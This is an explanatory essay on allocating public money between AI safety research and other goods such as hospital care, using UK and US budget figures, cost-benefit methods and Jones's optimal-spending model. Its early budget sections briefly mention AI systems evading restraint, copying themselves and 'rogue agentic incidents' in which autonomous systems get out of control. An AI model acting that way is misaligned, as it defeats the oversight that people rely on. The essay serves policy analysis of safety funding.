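# Allocating Public Money Between AI Safety Research and Other Goods Under Uncertainty

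## The budget choice and what governments now spend

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find and reduce their dangers. It includes alignment research, model testing and work on safeguards. Governments fund part of it from the same taxes that pay for hospitals and pandemic preparation. It is hard to say how much they should spend. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity, others think the chance is negligible, and nobody can measure it the way an insurer measures the chance of a house fire. It is just as unclear how much a given amount of research spending would reduce the danger.

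Alignment is the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, works on alignment and several related problems. Its staff test leading models before and after release to find out how much the models help with cyber attacks and how well their safeguards stop misuse. They study control, which means keeping oversight of a system even when it is somewhat misaligned. They also check whether AI systems can do AI research on their own, copy themselves or evade attempts to restrain them. AISI also studies how AI could sway people's views and how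 society could become more resilient as AI spreads, two topics at the edge of what the term safety research usually covers.

The dangers of AI range from a single cyber attack to global and existential catastrophe. A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Arguments for very large safety budgets rely mostly on the most severe dangers, for which there is the least evidence.

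### Opportunity cost, risk and uncertainty

Under a fixed budget, the opportunity cost of safety research is the best other use of the same money. A research programme can be well run, produce good results and still be a poor use of £100 million if a hospital trust would have done more with it. Governments can expand a budget by raising taxes or borrowing, but the opportunity cost is then whatever taxpayers or later governments would have bought with the money.

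The American budget for 2027 is a small example of this choice. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the president's request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the nearest American counterpart to AISI. The request would raise CAISI's funding by $17 million, cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million scheme for manufacturers. The House version of the budget restores the $175 million. Budget money is interchangeable, so nobody can say which cut would pay for CAISI's increase. But anyone who defends the increase has to show that it is a better use of the money than the most valuable item being cut, not just that testing AI models is useful.

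AI safety research and other public goods are harder to compare because their results are not equally predictable. Decision theorists speak of risk when one can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, as in roulette. A hospital treatment comes close to this, since the records of past patients give a fair idea of how many of the next thousand it will save. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, one knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities.

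An AI catastrophe looks more like the second. It has never happened, so there is no frequency to count, and today's systems differ so much from those of three years ago that even a long record might not help. People still estimate its probability, and much of the dispute over safety budgets is about whether those estimates are based on knowledge or only on a mood.

The usual method for weighing public projects is to calculate each project's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This is routine under risk, where the probabilities are known. Under Knightian uncertainty they are unknown, so a government must either supply them by judgement or choose by some other rule.

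### British spending

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also has priority access to computing power worth more than £1.5 billion, which the £66 million doesn't seem to include.

Another published figure is £240 million, from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets for several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it is part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which Highways Magazine says covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, close to the institute's figure. The two figures therefore seem to cover largely the same money, and adding them would count it twice.

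HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget, a few months after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, which greatly affects the size of the yearly increase. AISI's yearly budget would rise by about 60% if it spent the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027-28 to 2029-30, but would nearly triple for one year if it spent everything in that year.

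The £120 million arrived in a larger package under the heading of AI security, and most of that package is something else. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association of British technology firms, totals the security items at more than £415 million:

| Item in the 2026 Budget | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI systems, research, technical standards |
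| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats with AI; medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weak points in infrastructure with AI tools |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Cyber defence with AI agents |

Only the first row, 29% of the total, is AI safety research in the sense used here. The other three rows cover using AI to defend against germs and hackers. AI may make some of those germs and hackers more dangerous, so this spending could well reduce the harm AI does, but it doesn't fund work on understanding how AI systems behave or making them behave better. Quoting the £415 million as Britain's new safety research money would therefore overstate the amount about three and a half times.

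Professional Security (2026) reported that the Budget also gives £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", meaning cases in which AI systems that act on their own get out of control. This spending is harder to classify because such incidents are safety failures, but the unit's work is closer to emergency response than to research. A generous count would include it, bringing the total to £160 million.

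The UK government says that UK Research and Innovation, its main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. That is £400 million a year, about six times AISI's budget. This money is for AI research in general. Some of it may reach safety projects, but the headline figure doesn't show how much.

AISI leads the best-known British grant scheme, the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research. Its first grants went to 60 projects across eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed, so governments supplied less than £21.4 million. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds, as well as public bodies such as UK Research and Innovation and Australia's AI Safety Institute. DSIT did not break the total down by backer. AISI counts more than £15 million of grants among its own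 activities, so the £66 million a year may already include some of the project's public funding.

Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller programme, also under AISI, that offers up to £200,000 per project. Its £5 million budget would fund 25 projects at that maximum.

### American spending, and a sense of scale

American figures are lower and less consistent. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Federal Budget IQ quotes the congressional statement behind that number, which provides "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. Gates and Szakal, who work at NIST, put the figure at $11.0 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives an operational budget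 of $15 million. The figures may differ because they measure different things, namely what Congress set aside, what the agency plans around, and what the centre has to run on.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That funding ratio fits the $15 million figure for CAISI. At $10 million, the ratio would be nearly nine. Either way, Britain spends several times as much as the United States, despite having a far smaller economy. An opinion piece in Mint calls AISI the best-funded agency in the world for testing cutting-edge models. If that is right, no other government's testing body has a yearly budget much above $89 million.

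CAISI's budget may soon grow. The president's request would raise it to $28 million, while a House bill to write the centre into law would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, five times what his bill provides. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, he said, no one could yet know exactly what the centre would require. None of these proposals is law yet. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) explains that federal spending stays at last year's levels until 11 December 2026, when Congress must agree on the 2027 budget or extend the deadline.

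Not all of the new money would go to safety research either. One purpose of the $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal, is to test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which fits the definition well. They also list the worldwide adoption of American AI, which is trade promotion, and the analysis of Chinese models, which could be safety or intelligence work, depending on what the analysts look for.

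These sums are small compared with ordinary budget lines. The Budget that gave AISI £120 million also gave £400 million to equip the British Army with drones. In the United States, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposes $33.5 million for the federal coral reef programme in 2027, about three times the $11 million CAISI now gets. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the total for the spending bill that covers CAISI at $81.1 billion. CAISI's present funding would be about one dollar in every 7,400 of that.

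This comparison alone doesn't show that safety research gets too little money. A small budget is right if more money would achieve nothing, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House that the government struggles to recruit experts who can earn far more in private firms. More money can help with recruitment, but probably not in proportion to the amount spent. The comparison does show that governments could multiply these budgets several times without a visible change in national accounts, so the serious objection to an increase must be that the money would do more good elsewhere.

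### The billion-dollar example

A hypothetical choice, with numbers made up for illustration, makes that objection precise. A country of 330 million people has $1 billion and must spend all of it on either hospital care or AI safety research. The sum is much larger than today's budgets. It would fund AISI for eleven years at £66 million a year, or CAISI for about ninety years at $11 million a year.

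Health economists measure the benefits of hospital care in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. If hospital care yields one QALY for every $100,000, and each patient whose life it saves gains 25 QALYs, then saving one life costs $2.5 million and $1 billion saves 400 people. This cost per life is well below the roughly $10 million that American officials use as the value of a statistical life, a measure of what people would pay to avoid one death among them. The treatment is certain to work, so these 400 patients will not die of their illnesses if the government pays.

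The effect of the research depends on facts the government doesn't know when it chooses. Decision theorists call the ways those facts may turn out "states of the world", and this example has three. In the first, AI causes a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country whatever the government buys. In the second, a catastrophe kills everyone unless the government buys the research. In the third, there is no catastrophe and the research is unnecessary. The table shows the number of deaths under each option, excluding deaths from other causes, which are the same either way.

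| The government buys | Catastrophe whatever it buys | Catastrophe that only this research prevents | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 330,000,000 | 330,000,000 | 0 |
| Safety research | 330,000,000 | 400 | 400 |

The 400 deaths in the lower row are of patients whom the hospitals would have saved. They appear in both states in which the country survives, because the money for their treatment went to research instead. These deaths are the opportunity cost of the research. They make no difference in the left-hand column, because patients saved by the hospitals would then die with everyone else.

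Now let *p* be the probability of the preventable catastrophe and *u* the probability of the one that nothing prevents. Multiplying each number of deaths by its probability and adding along the rows gives the expected deaths:

- Hospital care: 330,000,000 × (*p* + *u*)
- Safety research: 330,000,000 × *u* + 400 × (1 − *u*)

The term 330,000,000 × *u* stands in both lines and drops out of the comparison. Research therefore leads to fewer expected deaths whenever

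330,000,000 × *p* > 400 × (1 − *u*).

If *u* is small, the right-hand side is close to 400, and the condition becomes *p* > 400 / 330,000,000, or about 1.2 in a million. A larger *u* lowers the threshold a little, because the patients are less likely to live to benefit from treatment. If unpreventable catastrophe has a 50% chance, the threshold falls to 0.6 in a million. The left-hand column therefore hardly affects the expected-value comparison. It will matter more under maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

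If *p* is one in 100,000, the research saves 3,300 lives in expectation, far more than the hospitals' 400. If *p* is one in a million, the research saves 330, slightly fewer than the hospitals. If *p* is one in ten million, it saves 33, and choosing it would mean letting 400 patients die to save less than a tenth as many people in expectation.

The same arithmetic applies if research only makes a disaster less likely, which is more realistic than assuming it either prevents the disaster or does nothing. Suppose the country faces a 1% chance of catastrophe and $1 billion of research lowers it to 0.999%. The cut is one in 100,000, and its expected value is the same as before, 3,300 lives. If the research lowers the chance only to 0.9999%, the cut is one in a million and the hospitals again have the higher expected value. The *p* in the table thus combines two unknowns: how likely a catastrophe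 is, and how much of that likelihood the $1 billion removes. A person can believe the danger is grave and still prefer the hospitals if they doubt that the research would reduce it much.

The example favors the research by assuming that it cannot backfire, for instance by making dangerous systems easier to build. But the example also leaves out deaths abroad and all later generations, and counting either would lower the threshold further.

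Even without them, 1.2 in a million is a very low threshold. Past cases can't show whether safety research meets it, though many people's first reaction is that it must. No one has a record that could distinguish a probability of one in 100,000, which would justify the spending, from one in ten million, which would not. The following sections discuss whether anyone can know such a probability well enough to spend $1 billion on it, and whether expected value is the right rule when no one can.

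## Cost-benefit analysis of a safety programme

The billion-dollar example compares deaths with deaths. Budget offices usually convert both sides to money instead, because much public spending has other benefits, such as shorter journeys or cleaner rivers, and money puts them all in one unit. For a safety programme, the conversion requires four numbers: how many people are at risk, how far the programme lowers each person's risk of death, what that reduction is worth to them, and a discount rate for benefits that arrive later. Governments know the size of the population and publish figures for the value of a risk reduction and for the discount rate. The result also depends heavily on how far the programme lowers the risk, and nobody has a comparable source for that number.

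### What a small cut in risk is worth

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not a price anyone has put on a particular life.

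Economists can estimate the $1,000 by asking people in surveys (stated preferences) or by watching what they do (revealed preferences), such as how much they pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The health department's and the Environmental Protection Agency's figures were slightly above $12 million.

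British departments use a similar figure, the value of a prevented fatality. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance they must follow when they propose significant spending, argues that leaving this figure out would in effect value human safety at zero.

The value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk. At $7 million per statistical life, a person would pay $3,850 to cut their risk of death over a decade by 0.055 percentage points, or $385 a year, which many Americans could afford. The same rate implies that they would pay $70,000 to remove a 1% risk and $7 million to escape certain death, which is more than most people own. Saving all 330 million Americans from certain death would be valued at $2,310 trillion, which no country could pay. A budget office can therefore use the method to assess a programme that makes a terrible event slightly less likely, but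 not to decide what a country should pay to escape a catastrophe that is otherwise certain.

Even at many times today's scale, AI safety research would probably make only a small difference to each person's risk, so the method applies. But it treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as no worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Someone who thinks the collapse of a society is worse than the sum of its deaths will find the resulting value too low.

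### Discounting

Governments give less weight to later benefits because people prefer to have good things sooner and the money could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. The present value of a benefit is its value on arrival divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the benefit arrives. At 7% over ten years, the divisor is 1.97, so the benefit counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

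Shulman and Thornley report that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, tells agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. British rates are lower for health and fall over time. The table shows how much $100 of benefit is worth today at each rate.

| Discount rate | Benefit in 10 years | Benefit in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | $51 | $2 |
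| US, 3% | $74 | $17 |
| UK standard, 3.5%, falling to 3% after year 30 | $71 | $15 |
| UK life and health, 1.5%, falling to about 1.3% after year 30 | $86 | $44 |

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) divides the standard British discount rate of 3.5% into 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% because people will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will mean less to them. Officials drop the 2% and use a rate of 1.5% for lives and health, since a year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

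The 1% for catastrophic risk allows for unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters. It also includes a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy. The 1% is an awkward fit for a safety programme. The chance of disaster is a reason to give later benefits less weight, but the 1% stays the same however much the programme lowers that chance. Over ten years this makes little difference, since removing the 1% would raise the value of a life saved at the end by only about 10%.

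The choice among the official rates matters moderately if the danger is a decade away, when the highest value in the table is 1.7 times the lowest, and far more if it is 60 years away, when the highest is about 25 times the lowest. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can therefore mostly ignore the argument over discount rates. The British rates may also change. Freeman and Groom delivered an independent review of them, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), in June, and HM Treasury has published a formal response.

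### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply these methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They want to show that the United States should spend far more on such dangers even if it cares only about people alive today, so that the case doesn't depend on longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list come to somewhat less:

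| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Measures against biological catastrophe in President Biden's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4bn |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and waste water | $122.4bn |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10bn |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10bn |
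| Total | $319.6bn |

Their central assumption is that the package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

1. They expect fewer than 9 billion people to be alive, so if a catastrophe kills 5 billion and everyone runs the same risk, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
2. A cut of 0.1 points in the probability of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
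3. Over 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% for ten years, $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion.

The benefits are 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley deliberately make several assumptions that are unfavourable to the package. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, and they use the highest discount rate with the lowest value of a statistical life. They count nothing for deaths abroad or for smaller disasters that the same measures might prevent. They calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, whose share of the benefit, $517 billion, still exceeds the cost.

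The package looks much better with the figures they consider more reasonable. Changing only the estimated cut in risk, to 0.5 points, brings the ratio of benefits to costs to over 5 by their calculation. (It should be about 8, since five times $646 billion is $3.2 trillion.) If they also value each life at $11.8 million and use a 3% discount rate, the benefits reach $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

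The benefits are about twelve times larger in the less cautious version than in the cautious one. Most of this improvement comes from the change from 0.1 to 0.5 points, which multiplies the benefits by five. The higher value of life and the lower discount rate together multiply them by about 2.5, and both rest on figures that agencies have published and defended.

Shulman and Thornley don't derive either number from a study of what the measures would achieve. They ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are unsure of, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would need more detail than they have room for. The argument has some merit, because they put the risk of global catastrophe over the decade at about 1.85%, using estimates by the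 philosopher Toby Ord, and a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove only about a twentieth of that. But no programme can remove more risk than there is, so a reader who thinks the risk is 0.05% would have to reject the 0.1-point figure.

### The AI part alone

A government can't tell from the package's result whether to fund the AI part. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, or 2.5%. The package would pass by the same margin if AI safety research achieved nothing and the other measures delivered the full 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley also don't say how much of the 0.1 points they expect from AI work.

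Break-even analysis gets round this by asking how large the AI contribution would have to be. On the cautious assumptions a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, so a cut worth $10 billion is

0.1 × 10 / 646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points.

This is about one chance in 65,000, so the $10 billion pays for itself if it prevents a catastrophe in one of every 65,000 imagined worlds. The table gives the same calculation for the whole package and for the less cautious values of life and discounting.

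| | $7m per life, 7% discount rate | $11.8m per life, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a cut of 0.1 points | $646bn | $1,610bn |
| Break-even cut, whole package ($400bn) | 0.062 points | 0.025 points |
| Break-even cut, AI part ($10bn) | 0.0015 points | 0.0006 points |

Whether a cut of 0.0015 percentage points is large depends on the size of the risk. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. If that risk is spread evenly, as Shulman and Thornley assume for the total, it comes to about 1.05% per decade, and the research would have to remove only about 1/700 of it. If the true risk is a hundred times smaller, the research would have to remove about 15% of it, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion. If it is a thousand times smaller, the research can't break even on these assumptions, because the required cut is larger than the whole risk. So people who think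 the risk is real but much smaller than Ord estimates can still find the spending worthwhile. But the break-even figure doesn't settle the dispute between people who think AI could well kill billions and people who think this is fantasy.

The 0.0015-point figure is net, so if some of the research backfires, the good effects must exceed the bad ones by that amount. It is also an average over the whole $10 billion, which pays for work on AI governance (the rules and institutions around AI) as well as safety research. If the first billion did most of the good, the $10 billion as a whole could pass the test even if the last few billion were wasted.

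Under a fixed budget, passing this test isn't enough to justify funding a programme, because other programmes pass too. The hospital care in the invented billion-dollar example costs $2.5 million per life saved. At $7 million per life, its benefits are 2.8 times its costs, compared with 1.6 times for Shulman and Thornley's package on cautious assumptions. To match the hospital care, $10 billion of AI research would have to cut the risk by about 0.0043 points, rather than 0.0015.

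### What British officials must do with such a risk

Several general rules in HM Treasury's Green Book apply to extinction risk and AI, although it has no procedure made for either. The Treasury tells officials to "proportionately" consider tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, and gives a potential pandemic as its example. It also warns that the usual ways of expressing uncertainty, such as a range that contains the true value with 90% probability, often miss these risks.

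The billion-dollar example shows why the warning is well founded. Suppose the research has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The 90% range for lives saved is then zero to zero, and the Treasury's ordinary "central estimate", the most likely value, is also zero. But the Treasury lets officials use the expected value as their central estimate, and that is 3,300 lives. An official following the guidance could therefore report either that the research will probably save nobody or that it beats the hospitals by a wide margin. The Treasury describes estimating the probabilities needed for an expected value as "often challenging and subjective" and accepts that officials can't always do it robustly.

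When officials can't put a benefit into money, they can still use break-even analysis, which the Green Book calls finding a switching value. They work out what the benefit would have to be worth to cover the programme's cost, then explain whether that is likely, given past evidence. They must calculate switching values at least for the option they prefer. For AI safety research the calculation is easy, as the previous pages show, but it is hard to explain whether the result is likely because there is no past evidence to compare 0.0015 points with.

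The same lack of a record makes it hard to correct for optimism bias. The rules require officials to raise estimated costs and lower estimated benefits, preferably by as much as similar projects have missed their forecasts. This is simple enough for a road, but a safety institute would need a record of predicted and achieved cuts in catastrophic risk, and nobody can observe the achieved cuts.

Departments may avoid the question by treating the work as national security, a category that includes cyber security and public safety. The Treasury regards effects on national security as generally impossible to express in money, and officials typically assess defence proposals by cost-effectiveness instead, taking the goal as given and looking for the cheapest way to reach it. This could help AISI choose between two methods of testing a model, but it couldn't show whether testing models is worth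 more than treating patients.

The Green Book allows officials to use ratios of benefits to costs only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, not to rank proposals with different objectives. A British official therefore may not put a ratio for AI safety next to one for hospital care and recommend the higher. Ministers make that choice, and they can do so without any common measure. The rule is reasonable because departments differ in which effects they monetise and which they leave out, so their ratios aren't really comparable. But following the official method perfectly would still leave open how to divide money between safety research and other goods.

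### American guidance and a proposal to change it

Circular A-4, issued in 2003 by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is a guide to analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB issued a revised version on 9 November 2023 and applied it to newly proposed rules from March 2024. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) ordered a return to the 2003 text, which OMB carried out on 12 February 2025. OMB's list of memoranda showed no later change by July 2026, so the 2003 version is still in force.

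Spending on AI safety research isn't a regulation, so it falls under a different document, Circular A-94, which covers the costs and benefits of federal programmes. The Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise revoked a version from November 2023 and brought back the one from 1992. American officials therefore assess AI programmes using guidance written in 1992 and AI regulations using guidance written in 2003.

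In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed adding an explicit discussion of catastrophic and existential risks to the 2003 text. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least tens of millions of people, a much lower threshold than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion. When he wrote, he knew of no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or controlling misaligned AI. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. An agency that does this dismisses the risk before calculating the value of reducing it. A risk of one in 65,000 looks like zero, but removing it is worth $10 billion on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures.

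His amendment would have agencies calculate costs and benefits for these risks as they do for others, state the uncertainty, and explain their reasons in words alongside the numbers. He wants to keep agencies from taking a dangerous step without examining it, or from dropping a useful safeguard because nobody can prove precisely how much good it would do. He rejects the view that some probabilities are too uncertain to estimate, arguing that officials who choose a policy are betting on some probability whether or not they write it down.

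Since A-4 covers only regulations, he adds two proposals that reach further. One is a set of non-binding principles under which agencies would keep a register of the extreme risks in their field and wouldn't ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary line. The other is an executive order requiring each relevant agency to report every year on those risks, with experts' estimates of their probability and size and proposals for action, including action by Congress. The yearly report probably matters most for AI safety budgets, because Congress decides how much CAISI gets and could use the report to compare the request for money with an estimate of the danger.

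Phillips-Robins wants reasons given alongside the numbers partly because many extreme risks have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve. In his example, the largest monthly rise in the American stock market between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a largest rise of about 16%. When a risk has a fat tail, a few terrible outcomes account for most of the expected cost, and there is the least data on those outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions the expected cost of climate change is infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly all its income to avoid the worst outcomes. Setting an upper limit on the possible loss, for instance the loss from human extinction, keeps the expected cost finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the limit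 is set.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation gives a finite result because they count a fixed number of deaths at a fixed price. The result would be many times larger if they also counted deaths abroad or added a further cost for extinction itself.

He also argues that an estimate of billions of lives saved is more likely to result from a mistake in the analysis than an estimate of ten. Officials should therefore give a very uncertain estimate less weight and rely more on what they know about similar programmes. In some models of this reasoning, a programme's expected value even falls as its promised benefits grow. Requiring officials to explain in words how a programme would work can help catch such mistakes, because they may realise that it would not work. Phillips-Robins also expects that written reasons would make agencies consult outside experts more closely and give Congress and the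 public specific claims to challenge.

This seems right for AI safety research. Supporters can claim that a programme would exceed the 0.0015 points, and opponents can deny it, without either side discussing the research. In a written case, officials would have to explain what the $10 billion would pay for, which failures in AI systems the work could find or fix, and why the companies that build the systems would use the results when doing so slows them down. Someone who knows the field can judge these claims one at a time. People would still disagree, and a fluent official can write a plausible case for almost anything. Phillips-Robins also gives no rule for what to do when the numbers support a programme but the reasons for it are weak, which is likely to be true of many proposals for AI safety research.

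## Models of how much to spend in total

Break-even analysis can show whether a programme is worth its cost, but not how large the whole budget should be. A few economists have addressed that question with models in which a society divides its income between consumption and safety. In the best known, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is right in most of the cases he considers, even if nobody cares about future generations. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, about 28,000 times CAISI's current $11 million.

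### Jones's condition for the best budget

A typical person in the model has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI causes human extinction with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If it doesn't, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which has value *V*. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

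*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that consumption gives during the period, and *β* is a discount factor for what comes later. Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI, so the person can't avoid the risk by forgoing AI.

At the best *x*, moving one more dollar from consumption to mitigation costs exactly as much as it gains. Economists call this the first-order condition:

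*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, times the discounted value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*) turns this into a statement about *s*, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

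Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the probability of extinction, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With a life valued at $10 million and average American consumption of about $56,000 a year, the multiple is about 180. For the other two factors Jones takes figures he finds plausible as minimums: a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size, and the risk is 1%. The product is

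0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so the best budget would be roughly 1.8% of income.

The 0.01 is a less reliable minimum than it looks. When a country spends almost nothing, spending 1% more barely changes the risk, so effectiveness measured this way depends on the budget it is meant to determine. Jones notes that his rough calculation ignores this, and he builds a fuller model that accounts for it.

### The full model and its results

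The fuller model needs a formula for how the risk responds to money. Jones uses

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything and *φ* is the fraction of it that money can remove. The rest remains however much the country spends. The number *α* sets how fast the removable part shrinks. Jones derives it from a more intuitive quantity, *ξ*, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent one entire year's GDP on mitigation.

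His baseline assumes a ten-year period and a 1% risk, half of which is removable, with *ξ* = 0.5. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also assumes that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much, so each further cut in living standards hurts more than the last.

With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and this budget removes two-thirds of that half, leaving a risk of 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one input at a time.

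| Case | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
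| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can mean a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the country can get most of that reduction for less money, and it stops spending at 12.5% of GDP. The last row adds a future generation as large as the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples what the country stands to lose.

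Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges: 0 to 2% for the initial risk, 0 to 100% for the removable share, 0 to 99% for *ξ*, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 to 20 years for the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%.

### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it protects. Putting *x* = 0 into the first-order condition, and using the approximation *α* ≈ *ξT*, where *T* is the length of the period in years, gives Jones's test for a zero budget:

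*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

*W* is the value of removing all of the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. Jones puts it at 0.6 in the baseline, where a life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the end of the decade and half of a 1% risk is removable. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if either the removable share or *ξ* were a fifth of its baseline value.

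But the factor *T* doesn't seem to belong in this test. Suppose the country spends one year's GDP on mitigation, spread over the decade, and removes half of the removable risk. Removing all of it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, so removing half is worth 0.3. The country pays 1 and gets 0.3, yet the test gives 3, which supports heavy spending. Paying every year for ten years buys about ten times as much safety as paying for one year, but it also costs ten times as much, and the test includes only the added safety.

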